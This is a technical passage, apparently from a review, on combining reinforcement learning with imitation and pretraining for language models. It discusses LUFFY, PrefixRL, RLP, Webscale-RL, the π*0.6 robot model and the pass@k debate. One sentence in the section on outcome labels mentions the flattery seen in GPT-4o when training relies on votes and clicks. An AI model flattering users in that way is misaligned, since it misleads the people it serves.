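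Training has to settle for a compromise, and Sakhi and colleagues derive its form. If ρ is now the factor by which an answer's probability changes, then

log ρ + τ · ρ = A/β

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, τ is about 1.08. The correct answer becomes 1.78 times as likely instead of 12.2 times, and a wrong one 0.74 times as likely instead of 1.65 times. The compromise reduces the largest factor most. The policy ends up right about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent under the original formula.

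Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, because the policy does not commit fully to a few old answers that happened to score well. Conservative Q-learning lowers value estimates for a similar reason. If the factors instead average less than 1, τ is negative, and the policy favours the best answers even more than their own factors imply. Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V from small groups, with the same β throughout, has this effect. Using a larger β for V moves OAPL back towards pessimism, which gives a theoretical reason for the adjustment that Ritter and colleagues made in practice.

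They tested their own version, which adds β to each advantage as in the example, on an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of four answers. When the answers were 32 updates old, their version remained stable for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL collapsed at small values of β. Their version was also more stable and reached higher rewards when the answers were 128 or 256 updates old. But they tested OAPL with a single β, while Ritter and colleagues used two. The tests support the explanation, but they don't show that the new method is better than OAPL as people would use it.

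### When every attempt fails

A model's old answers don't help with a problem it has never solved. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the group's average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO, as Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026). On such problems, a person or a stronger model could supply the correct answer that the group lacks.

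One way to use text the model did not just write is to include it in the group of answers, as LUFFY does (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*). The model writes seven answers to each problem, and the eighth is a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.

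If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is 1/8. The outside solution then has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the model's answers has an advantage of −0.125, so the model mostly learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1. If six of the seven are right, the average is 7/8 and the outside solution's advantage is only 0.125, so the imitation weakens automatically as the model learns to solve the problem.

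The importance ratio for the outside solution should have DeepSeek-R1's probabilities in the denominator. These are often unavailable, and the two models may split text into different tokens, so Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1. The ratio is then the probability p that the model in training gives the token, and the gradient with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p) times the advantage.

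The problem is that an unfamiliar token gets hardly any push. If DeepSeek-R1 introduces a useful step that the model would almost never take, training mostly reinforces the familiar words around that step. The model's output quickly loses variety. LUFFY replaces p with p/(p + 0.1), which strengthens the push on unlikely tokens. The table compares the resulting strengths for an advantage of 1.

| Token's probability | Plain imitation | Unshaped ratio | LUFFY |
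|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

LUFFY makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model gives a low but not negligible probability. On tokens the model would almost never write, it makes much smaller updates than plain imitation does.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using 45,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to them. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

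| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, LUFFY scored only about two points higher than imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but it took 77 hours on eight graphics processors instead of 130. In the other subjects, every method that used ordinary imitation scored about ten points lower than on-policy training, while LUFFY scored about the same as on-policy training.

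Without the reshaped weights, the model improved quickly at first but ended up only about level with on-policy training. Outside solutions helped most clearly when Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, was trained on a set of hard problems. Its reward fell to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

### Starting from part of a solution

A model can also start from part of a known solution without being trained to imitate it. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right one time in five. It then solves the problem about once in 3,000 attempts, and a group of eight attempts has a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a correct answer. If the model is given the first three steps, it finishes correctly 4 per cent of the time, and the group's chance rises to 28 per cent.

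Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, introduce PrefixRL, in which the model continues from the opening part, or prefix, of a correct solution. Training changes only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so prefix tokens that the model would be very unlikely to write can't destabilise it. POPE, another 2026 method, also starts rollouts from part of a known solution.

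The researchers chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model found one correct solution to each, then cut that solution at three random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length to make three prefixes. The model then trained on the 3,000 problems with prefixes and the 1,000 original problems.

The model won't be given a prefix when it is in use, so it must learn to solve problems without one. Setlur and colleagues tested whether it does by training only on problems with prefixes. The model first improved at continuing from prefixes of the lengths used in training, then from shorter ones, and finally without any. With very long prefixes the effect took longer to appear, but there was still some improvement after 800 training steps. They call this back-generalisation, and their theory does not explain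 it. It happens because the same network produces the text in every state, and it would be impossible if the model stored a separate rule for each one.

PrefixRL trains on a mixture of the original problems and problems with a solution prefix attached. If the prefixes come from correct solutions that some policy the model can represent could write in full, then any policy that is best on the mixture is also best on the original problems. In one constructed case, the number of attempts ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the number PrefixRL needs grows much more slowly because it can learn the last steps first and work backwards.

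On the original training problems, PrefixRL reached the same accuracy as imitation followed by reinforcement learning with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher. On AIME 2025, a competition outside the training set, it raised the share of correct first attempts from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent. It also beat LUFFY by more than ten points across three outside benchmarks. Solutions from a Qwen model worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own.

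The model could learn to use a different approach from the one in the prefix. On one problem, about 90 per cent of its answers at first used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the prefixes mentioned. During training it used that theorem less and Dirichlet's theorem more, although Dirichlet's theorem had appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of its early answers. The same change occurred when it solved the problem without a prefix.

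One objection is that the text a model writes after an expert's opening is not really its own. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOER* that such an opening puts the model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. They found that the model gave noticeably lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote there than to those it wrote from scratch. The objection applies to PrefixRL's training data and may explain why very long prefixes transfer slowly. It does not undermine the results, because Setlur and colleagues measured them without prefixes. But all the solutions in these experiments came from language models, and a human solution that skips steps a model needs to write out might be a worse starting point.

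### When imitation and reward conflict

The simplest way to combine outside solutions with reinforcement learning is to add a loss on those solutions to the reinforcement learning loss. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, this scored lower in mathematics than training with either loss alone, because the two losses can push the same probability in opposite directions.

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem correctly 60 per cent of the time when it uses coordinates. The recorded solutions all use a more elegant construction, which the model completes correctly only 10 per cent of the time. Training on imitation makes the model try the construction more often, while training on reward makes it use coordinates more often. If p is the probability that it tries the construction, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.5p, and an imitation loss with weight λ adds λ · log p to the objective. The combined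 objective is highest at p = 2λ. With λ = 0.05, the model tries the construction 10 per cent of the time and its average reward is 0.55. With λ = 0.4, it tries the construction 80 per cent of the time and its average reward falls to 0.20.

The conflict between imitation and reward may be temporary. If the model learns to finish the construction 90 per cent of the time, both favour starting it. A developer therefore has to decide how much reward to give up at first for a method that may increase reward later. Researchers face the same choice when they average imitation and reward gradients during pretraining.

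*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong the imitation should be. It trains the model on its own answers with a loss similar to OAPL's, and adds a second loss that imitates recorded solutions, many of them written by people. When the second loss had a weight of 0.001, training focused on copying the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model earned less reward than with weights of 0.0001 or 0.00001.

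In the main experiments, the imitation weight started at 0.00002 and shrank by 0.8 per cent at every step, which halves it about every 86 steps. The weight on correct answers rose from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps, and by then the imitation weight was almost zero. The hybrid was therefore more a gradual change from imitation to reinforcement learning than a lasting mixture. The model's scores fell early in training and then recovered. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

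| Model and task | GRPO | Advantage Matching, own answers | With recorded solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 38.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 68.1 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, coding | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |

Only the mathematics specialist gained much from the recorded solutions. Do and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was already closer to the recorded solutions, so the two losses conflicted less. This fits the evidence that fixed preference pairs work best when they resemble the model's own replies. The coding results fit this explanation less well, because recorded programs slightly helped the general model and slightly hurt the coding specialist. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance.

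### One loss for every kind of text

The conflict might be less severe if outside solutions and the model's own answers shared one loss. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the regression behind OAPL to do this. It keeps the starting model as the reference throughout training and estimates V once from 24 of that model's answers to each problem. The target for an answer then depends only on its reward and the probability the starting model gives it, regardless of who wrote it. A single store can therefore hold right and wrong outside solutions, the model's old answers and its latest ones.

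The model can learn from wrong solutions because the regression lowers their probability, whereas ordinary imitation has to leave them out. The formula for each answer is the same whoever wrote it, but the stored data determine which answers the model learns about and how much weight each kind gets.

This let the researchers change the data while using the same loss in every version. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 mathematics problems, with outside solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. They matched the budgets for generated answers and training steps across versions, and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

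| Data in the store | Correct answers | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside solutions and the starting model's answers | 38.3% | 55.8% |
| The model's latest answers only | 41.8% | 63.0% |
| The starting model's, older and latest answers | 42.7% | 64.6% |
| All of these | 44.6% | 68.5% |

Training on the fixed dataset scored 3.5 points lower than training on fresh answers alone, even though the dataset contained solutions by a much larger model. Keeping old answers alongside fresh ones added almost a point, and including outside solutions added about two more. Part of that last gain comes from information that the other versions with fresh answers never received, so a fairer comparison is with a model that first learned to imitate the same outside solutions and was then trained with a variant of GRPO. That model scored 42.2 per cent, with a pass@32 of 64.0 per cent.

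## Can reinforcement learning be part of pretraining?

The methods so far combine recorded text with reinforcement learning on tasks that have a known reward, most often mathematics. Such tasks are scarce. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing reinforcement learning datasets for language models contain fewer than 10 billion tokens. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses more than a trillion. So a model learns mostly by imitating text, and rewards are used only in a short final stage.

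Levine ended the 2022 blog post by proposing that offline reinforcement learning might one day change this by pretraining language models directly on mixed data from many tasks. Robotics researchers were already trying to pretrain models this way. Several groups have since brought reinforcement learning into pretraining, but most used a different method, in which the reward comes from the text itself. The model thinks, predicts what comes next, and gets a reward if the prediction is good, so nobody has to label the data.

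### Rewarding a better prediction

The simplest version is *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project. The model is given a text up to some point, writes out its reasoning, and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position and learns from them with GRPO.

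The training text was a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and the researchers skipped tokens that a small model could easily predict. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. Before training, this model correctly predicted the next token at the hardest positions in new text 20.4 per cent of the time without reasoning, but only 1.4 per cent of the time when it had to reason first. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 23.8 per cent. Much of the training must have gone into learning the unusual task of reasoning before predicting a token.

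The trained model also improved at solving problems, from 51.2 to 56.3 per cent on 200 test questions. After a short round of ordinary reinforcement learning, it reached 58.3 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for the original model after the same round. Dong and colleagues also tried ordinary next-token training on the same text, which lowered the score from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent. This is a poor baseline, because imitating short published solutions probably stopped the model from reasoning at length. They also do not report matching the amount of computation used in the two runs.

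An exact match gives no credit for a thought that makes the right token more likely without making it the model's final choice. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project at NVIDIA, reward the improvement itself:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the probability the model assigns after the thought, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions assigns without a thought.

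Suppose a text reads "The connection drops every hour, so update the", and the next word is "firmware". The model gives this word a probability of 0.05 without a thought, and 0.20 after a thought about what causes repeated drops. The reward for that thought is log(0.20/0.05) = log 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A thought that lowers the probability to 0.02 earns log 0.4, or about −0.92. Under Microsoft's rule, the helpful thought would usually earn nothing, because the model would then guess "firmware" only about one time in five.

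RLP picks one random token in each document, samples 16 thoughts before it and compares their rewards much as GRPO does. Training changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the thoughts, so it never directly raises the probability of "firmware".

Of the next-text methods, only RLP has been tested against ordinary pretraining at equal computation. The researchers used RLP to train a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, with 1.7 billion parameters on 170 million tokens of reasoning text. Ordinary pretraining could process about 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many, with the same computation. The average score over mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.2 per cent to 38.0 with ordinary pretraining and to 43.4 with RLP. RLP also worked on academic papers, textbooks and question-and-answer pairs from web pages, with average scores of about 42.

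Later training would probably have produced some of this gain anyway. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a partly pretrained 12-billion-parameter model for 250 million tokens, and gave a second copy another 200 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The RLP model scored 61.3 per cent and the other copy 42.8 per cent. After both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. A base model has often learned an answer but fails to reason towards it or to state it in the expected form, and the later stages correct this. The smaller model kept a lead of about three points after the same later training. But the researchers don't report putting the baseline with equal computation through this training, so we don't know how much of RLP's advantage over that baseline would last.

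The third design rewards a model for predicting whole sentences. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project known as RLPT, trains a model to predict the next sentence of a text, or a missing sentence from the text on both sides. Another language model compares the prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning is the same. The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, with added questions and answers for mathematics.

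Li and colleagues first fine-tuned their base models to follow instructions, since a model that can't follow the instruction to predict a sentence earns no reward. RLPT then raised the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model's score from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 20.6 to 27.2 on AIME 2024. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without RLPT, reached 27.6 on AIME 2024, and using both reached 29.9. They did not continue ordinary pretraining on the same text for comparison, so the gains could come partly from the text and the extra computation.

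| Method | What earns reward | Starting models | Comparison with ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | The exact next token or tokens | 14B, already able to reason | Same text, computation not reported as matched |
| RLP | A rise in the next token's log-probability | Base models, 1.7B to 14B | One test with equal computation |
| RLPT | A sentence with the same meaning | 3B to 8B, able to follow instructions | None |

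### Turning web pages into questions

A developer can also use pretraining documents to create more tasks for ordinary reinforcement learning. In Webscale-RL, a project at Salesforce, a language model first discards documents that are mostly menus or that make no sense on their own. It then assigns each remaining document up to three kinds of reader. A medical article might get a doctor, a patient and a health journalist. GPT-4.1 writes questions that these readers might ask, each with a short answer from the document, such as a number or a name. A smaller model checks that the document supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away.

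This produced 1.2 million questions from about a million documents. Cen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 150,000 of the questions with GRPO, and trained another copy on the documents by ordinary pretraining. They also trained both models on the same 10,000 worked examples, so that neither would lose points for failing to start an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

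| Training | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary pretraining on the documents | 39.9 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the questions | 43.7 | 58.0 | 52.1 |

Coding hardly improved, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of code in the documents.

Cen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning needs up to 100 times fewer tokens than ordinary pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning on questions written from about 10 million tokens of text worked as well as ordinary pretraining on a billion. These figures count only the source documents. They leave out the computation used to write the questions with GPT-4.1, sample the model's answers, and grade those answers with another model. Cen and colleagues name this grading as one of the bottlenecks to using the method on a larger scale. The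 comparison therefore shows that the method gets more out of a limited supply of text, but not that it uses less computation.

Short answers also leave out much of what a document can teach, such as how to explain a diagnosis to a worried parent. *ARES* (2026) therefore generates each question with a scoring guide that gives a weight to every point a good answer should cover. *Golden Goose* (2026) creates about 700,000 checkable tasks from web text that contains reasoning but no answer a program could verify.

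### Removing the question, and merging the stages

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced PreRL, short for "pre-train space" reinforcement learning. Despite its name, PreRL trains on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers and uses no pretraining text. The model reads a question x, writes a solution y and receives a reward as usual, but the update removes the question and raises or lowers the probability of the solution on its own, as if it were a document in a pretraining corpus.

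This can still change how the model answers the question, because the same network produces both probabilities. In a test with 400 sampled solutions, a small training step that made a solution more likely without its question never made it less likely with the question. PreRL kept up with ordinary reinforcement learning for about 150 steps and then collapsed. Reinforcing correct solutions made the model worse. Making only the wrong ones less likely worked well at first. After 20 steps, the model changed its approach about 15 times as often and checked its own reasoning about 6.5 times as often. Eventually, the model's answers became too long for training to continue.

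Tan and colleagues therefore begin with a short phase that lowers the probability of wrong solutions without showing the model the questions, then switch to GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.5 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.8 for GRPO alone and 57.0 for the best of the other methods they tried. PreRL may be a useful way to start reinforcement learning, but it does not address the shortage of tasks.

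*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., October 2026) went further and argued that the separate stages of training are unnecessary. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already minimize the same loss, the negative log-probability of the given text. Reinforcement learning can use this loss too, with the model's own correct answers as the text. If two of eight answers to a question are right, each right answer gets a weight of 8/2 = 4 and each wrong one gets 0. The weights average 1 over the eight answers, so a question the model rarely solves counts as much as an easy one, provided at least one answer is right.

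This is filtered fine-tuning with fresh answers and new weights. A single batch can mix web text, worked solutions and the model's latest correct answers, and the developer only has to decide how much of each to use and when. As with other kinds of filtering, the model learns nothing from wrong answers.

The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles. The usual, staged schedule placed the worked puzzles between pretraining and reinforcement learning, while the unified schedule used them in the last part of pretraining and again alongside the model's own answers. The best unified schedule ended with higher accuracy than the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. With equal total computation, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets and unified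 training at the largest ones. On the larger puzzles, unified training was ahead at almost every budget.

Mixing also reduced forgetting. Before reinforcement learning began, the unified models still predicted general text about as well as a model trained only on such text, while the staged models had become noticeably worse at it. In a second experiment, a 0.76-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, with up to 5 per cent of the tokens from a mixed collection of web text, code and reasoning. More of this text made the model slightly less accurate at mathematics and less accurate at coding. But when the researchers later trained all the models on coding, those that had kept some mixed text performed better than the staged model.

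These models are very small, and their own answers still entered the mixture only after most of pretraining was over. How early reinforcement learning can usefully begin depends on when a model starts to solve some problems by itself.

### Is matching the text a good goal?

One objection to rewarding predictions is that a text can continue in many acceptable ways. Suppose that after "The customer restarted the", the next word in similar texts is "router" 50 per cent of the time, "modem" 30 per cent and "laptop" 20 per cent. With a reward of 1 for an exact match, a model that always guesses "router" gets an average reward of 0.5. A model that guesses each word as often as it occurs in those texts averages only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Training therefore favours the most common word, and a sensible alternative gets no reward when the author chose a different word.

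RLP handles this better because its reward is highest on average when the model's probabilities match those in the data. A thought that leads the model to give the three words their true probabilities gets a reward about 0.52 nats higher, on average, than one that leads it to give "router" 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. RLPT's judge accepts different wording but not different content. If the text continues with an example and the model predicts a warning, the reward is 0 even if the warning is just as good.

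Li and colleagues first used a strict judge that required the prediction to mean the same as exactly one sentence. This caused trouble because the model often wrote enough to cover several sentences, and some sentences contain a single formula while others finish a whole calculation. Accepting any prediction that matched the beginning of the following text made training more stable and improved the results in mathematics. This solved the problem of length, but the model still has to predict which of several directions the author took. Questions with one right answer, as in Webscale-RL, mostly avoid this difficulty, but they cover only the parts of a document that have such answers.

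A second difficulty is the amount of computation. RLP can generate 32,768 tokens for a single reward, from 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. At that length, applying RLP to every token of a trillion-token corpus would mean generating about 33,000 trillion tokens. Limiting thoughts to 64 tokens would reduce the computation, but the model's average score with that limit was 11.5 per cent, far below where it had started, compared with 42.2 per cent at the full length. Reinforcement Pre-Training allows up to 65,536 generated tokens per position.

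The three methods that reward predictions start from models that have already had ordinary pretraining, so none of them tests reinforcement learning from the start of training. RLP also rewards only one token per document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe their method as part of the last phase of pretraining, which fairly describes all three methods at present. They add a stage between imitation and the usual reinforcement learning. RLP's test at equal computation suggests that such a stage can be worth the computation for a small model.

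The most important objection, if the goal is to do better than people, is that the reward still comes from matching what they wrote. Suppose 60 per cent of forum posts about an equation give the wrong answer, 12, and 40 per cent give the right one, 8. A thought that solves the equation and leaves the model 99 per cent sure of 8 will do badly at predicting these posts. A thought about the common mistake, which leads the model to give 12 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, gets about 2.1 nats more reward on average. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their expected reward equals the reduction in the model's prediction error. The best possible thoughts would therefore make the model predict the corpus perfectly, including its mistakes.

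A model that learns to predict text can still gain abilities that the text's writers lacked. For example, the published answer to a competition problem may have taken hours of work and several corrections, but a model that predicts it after a minute of reasoning has had to solve the problem in that time. The improvements in mathematics probably come from texts like this, in which the next words are usually correct. But the corpus determines whether the model learns the truth or a common error, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Webscale-RL has a similar limit, because it checks answers against the source document and so treats the document's mistakes as correct.

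### Learning from outcomes instead

Levine proposed rewarding success at a task. The clearest large example comes from robotics. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, trained a model that controls a robot's arms based on camera images and a written instruction. The model was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot.

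Each recorded episode is labeled as a success or failure. A separate network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty if the attempt will fail. The advantage of the actions between two predictions is the drop in predicted steps minus the number of steps taken. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps to fold, and 50 steps later it predicts only 30 more. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 20. If the network instead predicts 80 more steps, perhaps because the robot has dropped a sleeve, the advantage is −30.

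The policy then learns to imitate all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input, depending on whether the advantage passes a threshold set for that task. When the robot is working, the input includes "Advantage: positive". Decision Transformer also conditions imitation on reward, but it uses the total for a whole episode. Labelling short stretches lets π\*0.6 learn from the good parts of a failed attempt and avoid the clumsy parts of a successful one.

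For each job, Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and let the robot practise. They added its attempts and any corrections by human operators to the data, updated the value estimates and trained the policy again. This more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. The researchers also tried PPO and a method that weights imitation by advantage on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. Both produced far fewer successful folds per hour than their own method.

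The largest gains came from the robot's own practice, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed during pretraining. Amin and colleagues report that pretraining with advantage labels followed by fine-tuning worked better than standard supervised training, but by a smaller margin. Another limitation is that the value network is a Monte Carlo critic, so it has no explicit way to stitch episodes together. They chose it because it was simple and reliable, and acknowledge that a Q-function could in principle do better.

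A text version would need similar labels on a large and varied part of the pretraining data. Some text already comes with outcomes, such as programs with test results, support chats with notes, and lessons with exam marks. A value network could learn from these records how much each passage helped, and training could put "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before the passage, as it does for the robot.

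Most web pages have no such outcome, and many have no clear task. People judged whether each of the robot's evaluation attempts succeeded, but it is hard to say what success would mean for an encyclopedia article or a diary. Votes and clicks are plentiful, but training on them risks the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o. The labels would also have to be comparable between tasks. Amin and colleagues scale the step counts and set the threshold separately for each task, which they can do because every episode comes with the robot's task instruction. For text, a person or a model would first have to work out which documents are attempts at the same task.

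Failures are also rarer in published text than in a robot's records. Journals publish finished proofs but leave out the failed attempts, so a value network would have few examples of bad steps to learn from. Version histories, exam scripts and support logs contain more failures, but firms and schools keep most of this material private.

However, not all of the training data would need labels. Amin and colleagues leave out the advantage label at random during training, so the policy also learns to act without one. A language model could similarly learn from unlabelled pages by ordinary prediction, and from records labelled with their advantage. It would learn about language and the world from the pages, and learn which of people's actions work from the labelled records.

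## How much must a model learn from data first, and what does reinforcement learning add?

A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. It must first learn from data. Since 2025, researchers have disputed what reinforcement learning then adds. It may only make the model choose its best existing answers more often, in which case the data limit what the model can do, or it may also produce new abilities that go beyond that limit.

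### The case that it adds little

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 answers sampled per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

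The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

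After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so most of the later improvement did not generalize. Meanwhile, the share of new problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions the trained model wrote, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, mostly favours answers the base model could already give.

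Their explanation is that there are so many possible texts that reinforcement learning can only sample what the base model is already likely to write, and most text unlike that is nonsense that earns no reward. Imitating a stronger model avoids this problem. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model however many attempts each was given.

After reinforcement learning, the model solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts, and its less varied output was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems. The choice among the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried made little difference.

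*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report from November, describes a similar result. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, and the team cancelled a planned longer run. The result gives no sign that training enabled the model to solve more problems, though a difference of one is too small to show that it could solve fewer.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

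Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises the rate for A to 90 per cent and lowers the rate for B to 0.1 per cent. The average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, so a user who gets one answer is much better off with the trained model. But in 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems at least once, while the trained model has only a 23 per cent chance of solving B. The average pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100 to 61 per cent.

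To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 of 128 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1.6 per cent and pass@64 is 75 per cent.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

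It is hard to define a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024), and researchers will probably record the problem as unsolved. If training raises the rate to one in ten, they will record a new ability, although the model could already write the solution.

The measure also has little room to rise when the base model already does well. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model had a pass@256 of 96.2 per cent on the MATH500 problems, so training could hardly have increased the number it could solve. An average can also hide changes, because a model that becomes able to solve five new problems but can no longer solve five others has the same score as before.

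### Problems the base model had failed

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, avoid both difficulties by testing models only on problems that their base models failed in all 1,024 attempts. The problems are school competition mathematics, and stronger models can solve them.

They included two models from ProRL, a 2025 project that claimed prolonged reinforcement learning does give models new abilities. ProRL trains for many more steps than usual on a wide variety of tasks. It also periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty, so the policy can keep moving away from where it started.

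| Trained model | Further training | Problems its base model failed | Solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning, for longer | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
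| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The first ProRL model solved nine new problems and the second solved eleven, so the longer training added little. Some of these successes may be luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing all of the first 1,024 attempts and a 64 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 1,024. A second batch of answers from the base model would therefore be a useful comparison.

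Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its training was designed to keep its output varied. The models trained to imitate a stronger model did best by far, although they also had different base models and training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that small models can learn to solve these problems but seldom discover the solutions through reinforcement learning alone.

Training objectives other than GRPO's may help a model solve more of the problems that its base model doesn't. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a new objective solved every AIME 2025 problem that its base model or a GRPO-trained version solved in 4,096 attempts, plus three that neither did. Three problems are a small sample, but OAPL also kept more variety than GRPO, so some of the narrowing may come from GRPO.

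### Combining skills

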